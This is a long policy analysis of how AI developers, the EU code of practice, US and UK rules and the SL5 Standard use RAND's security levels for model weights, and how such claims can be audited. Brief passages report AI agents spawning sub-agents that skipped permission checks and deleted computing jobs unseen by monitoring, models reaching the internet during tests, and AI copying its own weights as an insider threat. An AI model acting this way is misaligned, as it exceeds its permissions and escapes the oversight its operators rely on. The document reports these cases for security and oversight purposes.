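Many developers do not use the levels. Among those compared here, Magic, a small company that builds AI for writing software, comes closest to using them. It drew the security measures in its *AGI Readiness Policy* of July 2024 from RAND's recommendations, and aimed to make theft extremely difficult, first for non-state attackers and eventually for states. Magic would introduce the measures if it saw evidence that its models were becoming capable in the risk areas it was tracking. It did not specify which level the measures would meet together.

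The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists its own security controls for models with "High" capability, under headings such as defence in depth and access management. OpenAI had not yet specified controls for the next category, "Critical", and said it would halt further development of such a model until it had. This is a stronger promise than most developers have attached to RAND's levels, but OpenAI itself will decide whether the controls are sufficient.

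Microsoft and xAI described attackers in their own words. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) calls for high-risk models to be protected against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, which is almost the same as RAND's goal for SL3. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets the goal of preventing theft by "a motivated non-state actor", a description that clearly covers a crime syndicate and may also cover a disgruntled employee.

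Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) relies on the security of the company's existing cloud business, including its Nitro System hardware, which isolates customers' computing from Amazon's own staff. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) would limit access to the company's most dangerous models to a small number of people and protect the models against hacking, as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta did not specify which attackers it aimed to stop, so readers cannot place its goal on RAND's scale.

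| Framework | Date | RAND's work in the text | Use, or what the developer has instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | Forthcoming report, no level | Source of measures; binding commitment to ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, version 2.1 | March 2025 | Report, no level | Source of measures "where appropriate"; binding commitment to ASL-3, including most insiders |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | May 2025 | Report, no level | As version 2.1, without insiders who can reach systems that process weights |
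| Anthropic, announcement of version 3.0 | February 2026 | SL5 | Reason why it cannot meet a commitment alone |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | SL4 | Recommended minimum for the industry |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | May 2024 | Own tiers, 0 to 4 | Own scale |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | February and September 2025 | SL2 to SL4 | Recommended minimum for the industry |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | April 2026 | Reportedly "Security Level 2+" | Recommended minimum, partly outside RAND's scale |
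| Magic | July 2024 | Report, no level | Source of measures |
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | No level | Own list of controls; promise to halt at "Critical" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | No level | Own goal, close to SL3 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | No level | Security of its cloud services |
| Meta | February 2025 | No level | Restricted access, no named attacker |
| xAI | August 2025 | No level | Own goal: stop a motivated non-state actor |

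Developers have a reason to make promises in their own terms, which they can revise later. Anthropic wrote the definition of ASL-3, so it could narrow the standard by editing a footnote. If it had promised SL3 instead, it would have had to announce that it no longer aimed for SL3, and critics could have compared the new policy with RAND's definition, which Anthropic did not control.

Developers also have better reasons not to adopt the levels word for word. RAND's benchmarks contain inconsistent figures, and a company that promised to meet SL4 exactly as written might have to cap its output at a rate too low for any mass-market product. A developer could avoid this by committing to the security goal and explaining where it departs from the benchmark. Microsoft would need to change very little, because its wording is already close to SL3.

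## How public codes and later standards use the levels

The March 2025 draft of a European code of practice for AI proposed SL3 as the minimum security goal for companies that sign the code. The July version dropped the name from the security commitment but kept RAND's description of the attackers. The main American and British rules on AI security do not name the levels. An industry group has begun to turn SL5 into requirements that an assessor could check.

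### SL3 in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A company can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that it complies, though signing is not conclusive proof. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part.

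The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) would have required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" by stopping well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders. It would also have required them to meet higher goals, such as SL4 and SL5, under conditions set out in a separate document. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also names RAND SL3 in an example framework for developers.

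The drafters chose SL3's security goal, not its benchmark, which kept RAND's inconsistent figures out of the code. But they also applied SL3 beyond the model weights RAND wrote it for. Signatories would also have had to protect algorithmic insights, training data and training code.

The final text of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* appeared in July 2025. It requires each signatory to write its own Security Goal, which specifies "the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against". The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do. Neither the security commitment nor the accompanying list of measures mentions SL3.

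RAND's attackers still appear in the code's glossary. Its definition of an outside non-state threat matches RAND's OC3 outsiders, including the team of ten professionals and the several months they spend. The only difference in the figures is that the budget is €1 million instead of $1 million, which was about a sixth more at the exchange rate of the time. The code defines insiders more broadly than RAND does, including accidental leaks and AI models that copy their own weights out of the company.

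| | Draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum goal | RAND's SL3 goal or equivalent | The signatory's own goal, which must cover non-state outsiders and insiders |
| State attackers | SL4 and SL5 given as examples of higher goals | Covered if the signatory should expect them |
| What to protect | Unreleased weights, algorithmic insights, training data and code | Models and their physical infrastructure |
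| Measures | In a separate document | In an appendix, with substitutes allowed |

The change makes little difference to a company that could not stop a criminal syndicate, because such a company would miss both the draft's minimum and any goal the final text allows. The change matters more for a company whose models might interest a foreign state. That company now has to judge for itself whether to expect an attack by a state and how to describe the attackers. One company might write "leading state hacking groups" and another "highly capable adversaries", and the regulator would have to work out whether they meant the same thing.

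The final text also gives signatories more freedom to decide how reliable their defences must be. RAND's goal is that a system "can likely thwart" the attackers. A signatory must instead make the remaining risk "acceptable", using criteria that it chooses and justifies. Two companies could both name RAND's ten hackers in their goals, but one might accept stopping them 60% of the time while the other aims for 95%.

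The EU code gives signatories a list of security measures, each with a stated objective. A company can substitute another measure that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises the models covered by the code. RAND also accepted equivalent measures, but did not require companies to justify them to a regulator.

The code's list overlaps with several of RAND's levels. RAND has companies separate the guest network from the work network at SL2, and background checks start at SL3. Confidential computing, which signatories must use "as appropriate", starts at SL4. The code leaves out most of RAND's numbers. Signatories must limit how many people have direct access to the weights, but can choose the limit. They do not have to build independent security layers or get a second person's approval for changes to sensitive code. A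 company could therefore do everything on the code's list and still fall well short of the SL3 benchmark.

The reporting rules require signatories to explain how their measures meet their goal, including how far those measures align with international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". A company can still tell the AI Office that it is aiming for SL3, but it does not have to.

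Samwald and colleagues also exempt any model that is less capable than one the public can already download. This addresses the objection that guarding weights is pointless when models that anyone can download are just as good. For other models, the duty to protect the weights lasts until the company releases or securely deletes them.

The drafters may have dropped SL3 to avoid making a European code depend on a document that only RAND could correct. They had also said in the draft that they wanted to avoid unnecessary "proxy terms". Copying the description of the attackers into their own glossary kept most of SL3's meaning and gave them control of the wording, but readers can no longer compare signatories by a single label.

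### American and British rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from being altered or transferred by people inside or outside the company. The law does not name RAND's levels, and it does not specify how strong the protection must be or which attackers it should stop. A developer could satisfy this part of the law by accurately describing either SL2 or SL4 measures.

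New York's RAISE Act does not name the levels either. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to have "reasonable" protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated actors. Foreign intelligence services and capable criminal gangs are both sophisticated actors, but RAND puts the defences against them at different levels. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law.

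In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address insiders, supply chains and theft, among other risks, and build on existing government frameworks. The act does not mention RAND's levels.

NIST is writing a series of overlays that adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to particular uses of AI. It first named the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems and later renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. NIST organises the overlays by how an organisation uses AI, whereas RAND organised its levels by who might attack.

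The starting point for these overlays is also fairly low for a frontier developer. NIST (2026) proposed to assume that organisations using predictive AI already have the catalogue's "moderate" set of controls, the middle of three. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, recommended that AI data centres start from the "high" set until they have their own standard. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also says that existing data centre standards, except those for classified work, rarely include enough protection against eavesdropping on a machine's electromagnetic signals.

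The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to retirement and include a general duty to identify, track and protect assets such as models. The code does not use RAND's levels or set different requirements for different classes of attacker.

These rules cover many kinds of company and AI system, most of which will never interest a foreign intelligence service, so general security requirements make sense. The California and New York laws are the exceptions because they target the largest developers of frontier models. Legislators there could have asked each developer to name the attackers it expects to stop, as the EU code does, without adopting RAND's levels.

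### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard is the most detailed attempt to turn one of RAND's levels into requirements. Its sponsor, the SL5 Task Force, started in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The task force wrote in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that the industry, on its present course, would probably automate AI research before it reached SL5. The group wants American AI companies to be able to move to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, but it does not want every developer to do so immediately.

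Many of the people involved come from the companies that would have to use the standard. Thiergart and colleagues thank Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who also advised RAND on the 2024 report, and OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. They also thank Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, and two people from Irregular, the firm Dan Lahav runs. They add that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

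The SL5 Standard is an overlay on the SP 800-53 control catalogue, like NIST's own AI overlays. Thiergart and colleagues chose this format because high-security organisations already use the catalogue, and because an overlay shows only what SL5 adds to it. As of its June 2026 update, the standard covered 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's 20 families.

Many of NIST's controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. PE-3(8), for example, calls for access control vestibules (small spaces between two interlocking doors) at locations the organisation chooses. The SL5 Standard fills the blank with every entrance and exit of a "Red Zone", the hardened area where a company may store or process protected information. It also adds guidance that the doors need multi-factor authentication and sensors to stop one person from following another through.

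RAND's lists have a looser connection to NIST's work. RAND tagged groups of measures with categories from the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, but the categories are very broad. The tag PR.DS, for data security, covers encrypting the weights, guarding the data centre and training the model to resist attacks, so an assessor reporting a failure would have to quote the measure itself. RAND's separate guide, *Baseline Security Controls*, gives each control its own identifier. COP.ACA-2, for instance, restricts who can start or change a training run.

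The 43 controls are only part of what SL5 requires, because the draft starts with the work that takes longest. For example, a company has to approach chip makers while they are still planning a design. A developer that adopted all 43 would still need most of the controls in existing high-security rules.

The complete overlay will build on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's requirements for cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret. RAND's requirement for SL5 is higher, equivalent to the protection for Top Secret material. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the SL5 Standard takes its building requirements from the rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. These requirements include a security response to alarms within 5 minutes where staff leave such material out, and within 15 minutes where they lock it away.

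In other ways the Task Force expects more than RAND did. The SL5 Standard also covers tampering and disruption, which RAND set aside, and protects research, software, and the data going into and coming out of the models. It treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself as a kind of insider, but does not yet include defences designed specifically against such a model. A developer could reach RAND's SL5 without meeting the Task Force's version, so anyone who claims SL5 will need to say which version they mean.

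Some of the requirements would be expensive to follow. Systems that handle the weights must sit inside a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the network in a single building. Companies may not connect two enclaves directly by network, and staff must carry large transfers between them on encrypted discs. This is a serious problem for a company that trains one model across several data centres, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest the sites might instead swap discs once a day, but they call this speculative and ask for better ideas.

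### From a measure to a check

RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for a trusted colleague beside everyone who works with the system. An assessor would have to decide who counts as trusted, when the rule applies, and what evidence to look at. Thiergart and colleagues answer these questions under the control PE-2(3), which restricts who may enter a building without an escort:

- Employees have one of five sensitivity levels, and only those at the highest, SenL-5, may enter a Red Zone unescorted. The vetting for this level includes interviews with the employee and with referees.
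- Two authorised people must be present at all times.
- Someone at SenL-5 must continuously escort everyone else, including suppliers and employees one level down, and the company must log what they do.

An assessor can compare the door records with the list of SenL-5 staff. If the records show one person alone in a Red Zone for ten minutes, the company has broken the rule. Two assessors with the same records should reach the same answer, but they might not under RAND's version.

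A company can pass this check and still miss the security goal, because the check can show that two people were in the room but not that both were loyal. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a top-priority state operation, and they list this first among their open questions. A company might need access to government vetting, or new legal powers. Their rules on outside data have the same problem. Companies must hold outside data in a separate area and screen it for hidden attacks on AI models, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best screening available would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

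An assessor can only partly check RAND's output cap as the SL5 Standard restates it. The NIST control, SC-7(10), requires organisations to prevent data exfiltration and to run tests at a frequency they choose. The SL5 Standard adds that hardware must limit the rate at which data leaves a Weight Enclave. An assessor can find the device, try to send data faster than the limit, and ask for the dates of earlier tests, but the Standard doesn't specify the limit or how often to test.

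This omission could matter a great deal. Suppose two developers each have a 2-terabyte model. One caps outbound data at 63 kilobytes a second, so copying the whole file out would take a year. The other caps it at 6.3 kilobytes a second, so copying would take ten years. If a thief needs only a tenth of the file, the first developer is protected for about five weeks and the second for a year. Both could meet the standard, which requires only that theft be infeasible within "acceptable time scales". RAND's suggested figures had flaws, but developers could at least dispute them.

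### A national effort to reach SL5

The Task Force is trying to reach SL5 mainly through cooperation between companies. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that this would not be enough. He proposed a national programme lasting two or three years, with the White House coordinating the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments.

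Nevo gave two reasons why companies will not spend enough on security on their own. One is that they bear only a small part of the harm. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war, the developer's profits do not suffer in peacetime. The other is that a company that invests heavily in security may fall behind rivals that do not.

Most of Nevo's proposals would give developers better tools and knowledge. The government would release some of its anti-tampering technology for hardware and fund research into chips that resist physical attack. It would map the supply chain for AI components and might keep a reserve of the most critical ones, as it does with oil. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, break-ins and real employees' logins. These exercises would test the security goal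 more directly than any list of security measures can, because the testers would have some of the abilities of the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

The largest item is a secure data centre. Nevo suggested starting with a feasibility study, then building small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

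Nevo's proposed programme would give the country the option of using SL5, and officials could decide later whether to require it, pay for it or leave it to companies. This makes the proposal easier for developers to accept, because it would not slow their work in the meantime.

Having the option to move to SL5 later doesn't protect the weights in the meantime. A top-priority state operation can last for years, so attackers may already be inside a company's network, or have a copy of the weights, by the time the company decides to move. Even if the move takes only six months, a model that turns out to be dangerous at the end of its training would spend those months less secure than it would be at SL5. Nevo's pilot sites could help by taking in such a model quickly, but they couldn't undo an earlier theft. A developer would therefore need to decide to move before it was sure what its model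 could do.

### Why someone has to maintain a standard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND extended the levels to algorithmic insights. They identified 44 attack vectors, compared with 38 for weights, and defined separate levels for insights, ISL1 to ISL5.

The extension would have made the EU code unclear if the drafters had kept their March 2025 wording, which asked for SL3 protection for both weights and algorithmic insights. By July 2026, the two had separate scales with different measures. Signatories would have had to ask whether "RAND SL3" still meant the 2024 level for both, or now meant ISL3 for the insights. Whoever was in charge of the code would have had to decide, and say when the decision took effect.

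RAND mistakenly refers to "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels. NIST published this standard in 2019 for cryptographic modules, the devices or programs that encrypt data and hold the keys. Level 1 sets basic requirements, and a module at Level 2 must show signs of tampering. At Level 3 it must also detect when someone opens it and erase its keys, and at Level 4 it must withstand attacks from any side as well as extremes of voltage and temperature.

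RAND may have meant Level 4, the highest in FIPS 140-3, or it may have been thinking of a scale that does have a sixth level, such as the seven assurance levels of the Common Criteria. The Common Criteria levels mainly measure how thoroughly someone has checked a product's design, whereas FIPS 140-3 Level 4 puts much more weight on resisting physical attack. A developer might buy different hardware depending on which level it thought RAND meant.

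With a maintained standard, a reader could report the mistake, and the maintainers would decide what the text should say and publish a dated correction. Developers and assessors would then know which version applied. RAND did not commit to doing this for its benchmarks.

Thiergart and colleagues ask for Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between a company's sites. They also require each connection to pass through at least two of these devices in a row, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. They are not sure that Level 3 is enough against the strongest states. The NSA certifies better equipment, but only governments and their contractors can get it. The document has a version number and an address for comments, so they can change the requirement later without leaving readers to guess what they meant.

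Thiergart and colleagues' standard needs the same care, because it quotes NIST's controls word for word. It cites the December 2020 version of the catalogue, but its references also list a revision NIST released in August 2025. Whoever maintains the overlay has to check whether that revision changed any of the copied controls.

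## How to tell whether a developer has reached a level

If a developer says it is at SL3, the evidence it needs depends on whether it means that it has the measures on RAND's list, that an outsider has checked them, or that a crime syndicate or an insider who tried to steal the weights would probably fail.

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "We have the listed measures" | Disclosure: a published account of the measures in place, including exceptions | The developer may be mistaken about its own systems |
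| "An outsider has checked them" | Audit: a named auditor's verdict, with its date and scope | The auditor may have seen only some systems, or a measure may have stopped working since |
| "An attack of this class would fail" | Adversarial testing: results of simulated attacks by people with similar skills and resources | Real attackers may be more capable or more patient than the testers |

For example, a developer can disclose that it requires a second person to approve access to the weights. An auditor can pick 50 past requests and check each one for the second approval. A tester would try to reach the weights without making a request.

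RAND's benchmarks include outside reviews and simulated attacks. At SL2, an accredited outside organisation must review the system and try to break in before the company considers it secure. At SL4, software placed beside the weights keeps trying to copy itself and contact a server on the internet, and the isolation has failed if it succeeds. A team also starts at the machine that holds the weights and looks for ways to get data out, so it can skip the months a real attacker might spend reaching that machine.

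### How much a failed attack proves

One failed test attack is weak evidence of security, because a system that stops only half of all attacks has an even chance of passing. A system that stops 80 per cent would survive 14 independent tests in a row only about 4 per cent of the time, so 14 failed attacks would be good evidence that a system stops more than 80 per cent. But at the upper end of RAND's budgets, 14 full-scale operations would cost $14 million for OC3, $140 million for OC4 and $14 billion for OC5.

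Testers can save much of this by reusing their tools and starting from inside the network, but then someone has to judge how much harder the real attack would be. No private company could rehearse an operation on the scale of OC5, so a claim that such an attack would fail will always depend partly on expert judgement.

### Why a clean record proves little

A developer's weights may have been stolen without its knowledge, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. RAND warned that most advanced persistent threats, skilled attackers who stay inside a network, go undiscovered for years. It cited an earlier RAND study of zero-days and their use, which is only indirect evidence of how long intruders stay hidden. Criminals are easier to notice, since many demand a ransom or try to sell what they took. The absence of a known theft is therefore slightly better evidence of security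 against OC3 attackers than against states.

Suppose a weak developer has a 50 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year and a strong one has a 5 per cent chance. If only one theft in ten is discovered that year, the weak developer has a 95 per cent chance of no known theft and the strong one 99.5 per cent. Someone who thought a developer was equally likely to be weak or strong should, after a year with no known theft, raise the probability that it is strong only to about 51 per cent. If every theft were discovered, that probability would be 66 per cent.

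The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover any of this activity, and staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. If the agent had copied a file instead, nothing would have been missing, although other defences might have caught it.

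A developer with poor monitoring will also discover fewer thefts, so its record may look better than that of a developer that watches closely.

### The secrecy rule at SL4

Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, a developer should treat details of at least the significant parts of its weight security system as sensitive. Staff must store related documents securely and discuss the system only in places the company considers secure. Some monitoring should be invisible to most employees, with no documentation where they could find it. Even at SL3, most employees should not know which honeypots the company uses. An employee who suspected the company of overstating its level might therefore not know enough to say so.

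The public is least able to check a developer's security where a theft would do the most harm. A company at SL1 can reveal that it encrypts its weights and makes staff log in with a second factor, since attackers would expect this anyway, but a company claiming SL4 would break one of that level's rules if it described its defences in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

RAND's secrecy rule covers details of the system, so a developer can follow it and still publish information about how it tested the system. It can name the testers, give the dates, say which class of attacker they imitated and report whether they got the weights. A developer that publishes none of this can't fairly cite the SL4 benchmark as the reason.

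### What Anthropic has disclosed

In 2023, Anthropic promised a fuller list of ASL-3 measures. A commenter on the blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) pointed out that the list was still missing in the autumn of 2024. Anthropic has since published several partial lists.

| Date | What Anthropic published | What readers could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 17 planned controls, "many" of them already in place | Which ones were in place |
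| May 2025 | Four new controls in some detail and others in outline, out of more than 100 | What the remaining controls were, and how many exceptions they had |
| February 2026 | Ten "notable" controls | What a redacted note about one of them contained |
| August 2026 | Ten controls | Which six had redacted caveats, and what the caveats were |

Anthropic kept the October 2024 descriptions general to avoid compromising its defences. The blog post called them a useful statement of plans, but noted that the new policy left most decisions to the chief executive and one other officer. It said strong third-party auditing would have been more ambitious.

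Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published a year after RAND's report, comes closest to the promised list. The four controls it describes most fully are limits on the data leaving secure environments, a second person's approval for access to the weights, a ban on unapproved software on employees' devices, and stricter review of code changes. Anthropic called the data limits "preliminary" and did not give the rates. It usefully admitted that it planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, but did not say how many there were.

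Anthropic reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security and "security-adjacent" roles. This is just above the share RAND suggests for SL3, but RAND's figure includes only the security team.

Anthropic also listed outside certificates, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor checks that a company's controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security risks. Neither audit is designed to test whether a crime syndicate could steal a model. Outside experts had also audited an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic did not name them or publish their findings.

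### What the 2026 reports add

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes ten controls, each in a paragraph or less. Besides those already mentioned, they include hardware security keys, a ban on storing weights outside approved locations, and rules that reject sensitive requests from unapproved networks. Anthropic explained it had found the lists of required controls in its earlier policies "overly rigid".

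The descriptions contain one number that can be compared with RAND's. Anthropic requires holders of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. RAND's SL2 benchmark suggests using a hardware key again for sensitive actions if perhaps 60 seconds have passed since its last use. Anthropic's interval is 60 times as long, but this does not show that the company falls short of SL2, because the two rules may cover different actions. Anthropic also said in 2025 that each request for access to the weights needs a hardware key and a colleague's approval.

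Other figures, such as how many people can access the weights and how many independent layers protect them, would be more useful for judging whether a developer has reached SL3. Anthropic gave neither figure in its description of the ten controls.

Anthropic acknowledged that defending against "sophisticated" insiders and the most capable state attackers would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Because Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders broadly, this was a concession that it had not reached RAND's goal for SL3. The admission is the strongest public evidence of Anthropic's level, and it is easier to believe than a claim of strength would be.

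Anthropic published how often the software that monitors its AI agents for harmful actions caught simulated misbehaviour, including 91 per cent of 187 test cases in one set and all 37 in another. It published no such results for the ten weight security controls. Publishing a catch rate would reveal little about how a defence works, although a company with a low rate might reasonably want to fix the problem before announcing it.

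According to ai.rud.is, the August report had much the same list, but the caveats on six of the ten controls were blacked out. Readers therefore know that most of the controls have some limitation, but cannot fully rely on any particular one. Anthropic also stated that no frontier developer could yet stop the insiders and state attackers it had excluded. It can judge this well for itself, but much less well for its competitors.

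The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe what the companies intend to do or think is necessary. To show that it had reached a level, either company would have to report which measures were working and what happened when someone attacked them.

### When a declared measure is not working

Anthropic's 2025 report also announced filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the company later discovered the filters had blocked nothing from May 2025 to April 2026 for about 50,000 people whom outside vendors had hired to give feedback on the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic searched the conversations it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

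These filters do not protect the weights, but a weight security measure could fail in the same way. Anthropic described the safeguard in good faith while part of its own operation ran without it for eleven months. An auditor who tested only the public product would have found the filters working. For an audit to be useful, auditors have to look for places where a measure is missing, and repeat the search often enough that a gap does not last that long.

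Isolation can fail unnoticed too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment, which left the models connected to the internet. RAND's SL4 test, in which software inside the protected area keeps trying to get out, is meant to find such mistakes before they matter.

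A breach in April 2026 came closer to testing Anthropic's security against human attackers. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave access to Mythos Preview and other models for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and reported that nobody had reached any weights or customer data.

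The contractors could only use the models, so the breach doesn't show that Anthropic's weight security failed. But it raises doubts about one item in the SL3 benchmark, which requires suppliers with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. It also shows why good detection requires noticing a breach early as well as responding fast. The 90 minutes began when Anthropic found out, and a thief with two weeks of access to the weights themselves might have finished copying them by then.

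### Outside reviewers who see the secrets

Anthropic has already let an outsider read material it withholds from the public and publish an opinion on it. Anthropic (2025) gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, all the text it had removed from a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the full and redacted drafts, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

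Confidential access has also not stopped METR from disagreeing with a developer in public. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from AI that automates research as "very low". After seeing further confidential material, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported this rating.

A third exercise, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined the risks from AI agents inside four participating companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a minor detail or the main weakness.

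These reviews were about what AI systems might do, so they are not evidence that a criminal group would fail to steal the weights. But the same method could work for weight security, and METR has already tried something similar on Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. A METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking that system and found several new weaknesses. The public learned that the weaknesses existed and that Anthropic had fixed some of them, but not how to exploit the rest.

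Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request such a review of any Risk Report. The Trust also approves the reviewers, so the company can't simply pick a friendly one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report.

### Confidential audits and government assessors

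In a confidential audit, a developer would open its systems to a security firm that promised to keep the details secret. The firm would then publish a short verdict, which would be useful only if it stated which models and attackers it covered, when the tests took place, what the testers could do, and whether any serious weakness remained.

The assessment would also have to cover every place that holds the weights. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. An audit of Anthropic's own offices and accounts would leave out much of the equipment that runs the model and the cloud companies' staff who maintain it. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, but checking that they do is harder than putting the requirement in a contract.

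Anthropic also makes a version of Claude for national security customers, which runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need a security clearance and must work from accredited networks. Even if a government has examined those networks thoroughly, its approval is not evidence that copies of the model elsewhere are secure.

A private auditor may also hesitate to fail a developer that pays its fees and could hire a different auditor next year. The problem is smaller if an independent body chooses the auditor, or if the contract lets the auditor publish an unfavourable verdict without the developer's permission.

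Government assessors would depend less on the developer's money, and some would know from their own work how states attack. They could also read classified rules that a private firm might not be allowed to see. AI companies already give government bodies sensitive access. Anthropic said in its August statement that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off.

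However, an intelligence agency that found a zero-day while testing a developer's defences might keep it secret to use against other targets, which would leave the developer exposed. Foreign customers and governments might also distrust a verdict from the agency they most feared would steal the weights. Using assessors from two or more allied countries could make the verdict more credible, but more people would then know the developer's weaknesses.

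A good private firm can probably judge whether a developer has reached SL2 or SL3, because it can hire people with the skills of the attackers those levels are meant to stop. At SL4, RAND asks for outside testers with a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, and some former officials in private firms would qualify. At SL5, a credible test would probably need a government willing to use its best methods against a company it wanted to protect, and to tell the company what it found.

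## Whether the levels can serve as a benchmark of good practice

Even if an assessor could show that a developer had reached SL3, a court or regulator would still have to decide whether SL3 was enough. RAND did not write the levels to answer that question, but a rule-maker who wants a written account of adequate protection for model weights will probably start with RAND's lists.

### What counts as good practice

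The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, decides what counts as good practice in factories and chemical plants. *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), its guidance for inspectors, defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law when a firm applies them properly to a relevant case. The standards can come from HSE, another government department, a standards body or a trade federation. HSE may also accept an unwritten practice if it is well defined and the industry has followed it for long enough.

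Under this definition, a measure is good practice only if a regulator recognises it, so neither publication by RAND nor adoption by developers can make SL3 good practice. A measure that most firms use is common practice, which may or may not satisfy the law, while "best practice" usually means protection above the legal minimum. The EU came closest to recognising SL3 when the drafters of its code proposed the SL3 goal as a minimum, but they later removed the name.

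Recognition can shift the burden of proof. If a British firm on trial for a safety offence did not follow the relevant part of an approved code of practice, the court will find it at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way. A firm that followed the code has done enough to comply with the law on the points the code covers. If SL3 had this status, a developer whose weights had been stolen would have to justify each SL3 measure it had left out.

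An American case about tugboats shows how common practice can fall short. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of a radio weather forecast. The two tugs' captains missed the forecasts because their own radios were broken and the tugs' owner had not supplied any.

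In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held the tugs liable, along with the barges, which had also been unfit for the voyage. He wrote, as a general principle, that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what is required. However, he found that the trade had no custom at all on radio sets, since one company supplied them and the others relied on their crews to have them.

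The facts behind the ruling help show which security measures a court might expect. A radio set was cheap, fairly reliable if someone maintained it, and gave a tug warnings it could not get any other way. Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights is similar, because it needs only ordinary software and Anthropic says it already has this requirement. The special hardware at SL5 is different because no developer can buy it. A court that followed Hand would also care more about the one precaution that would have prevented the theft than about whether the developer had reached a particular level.

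### State of the art and the German scale

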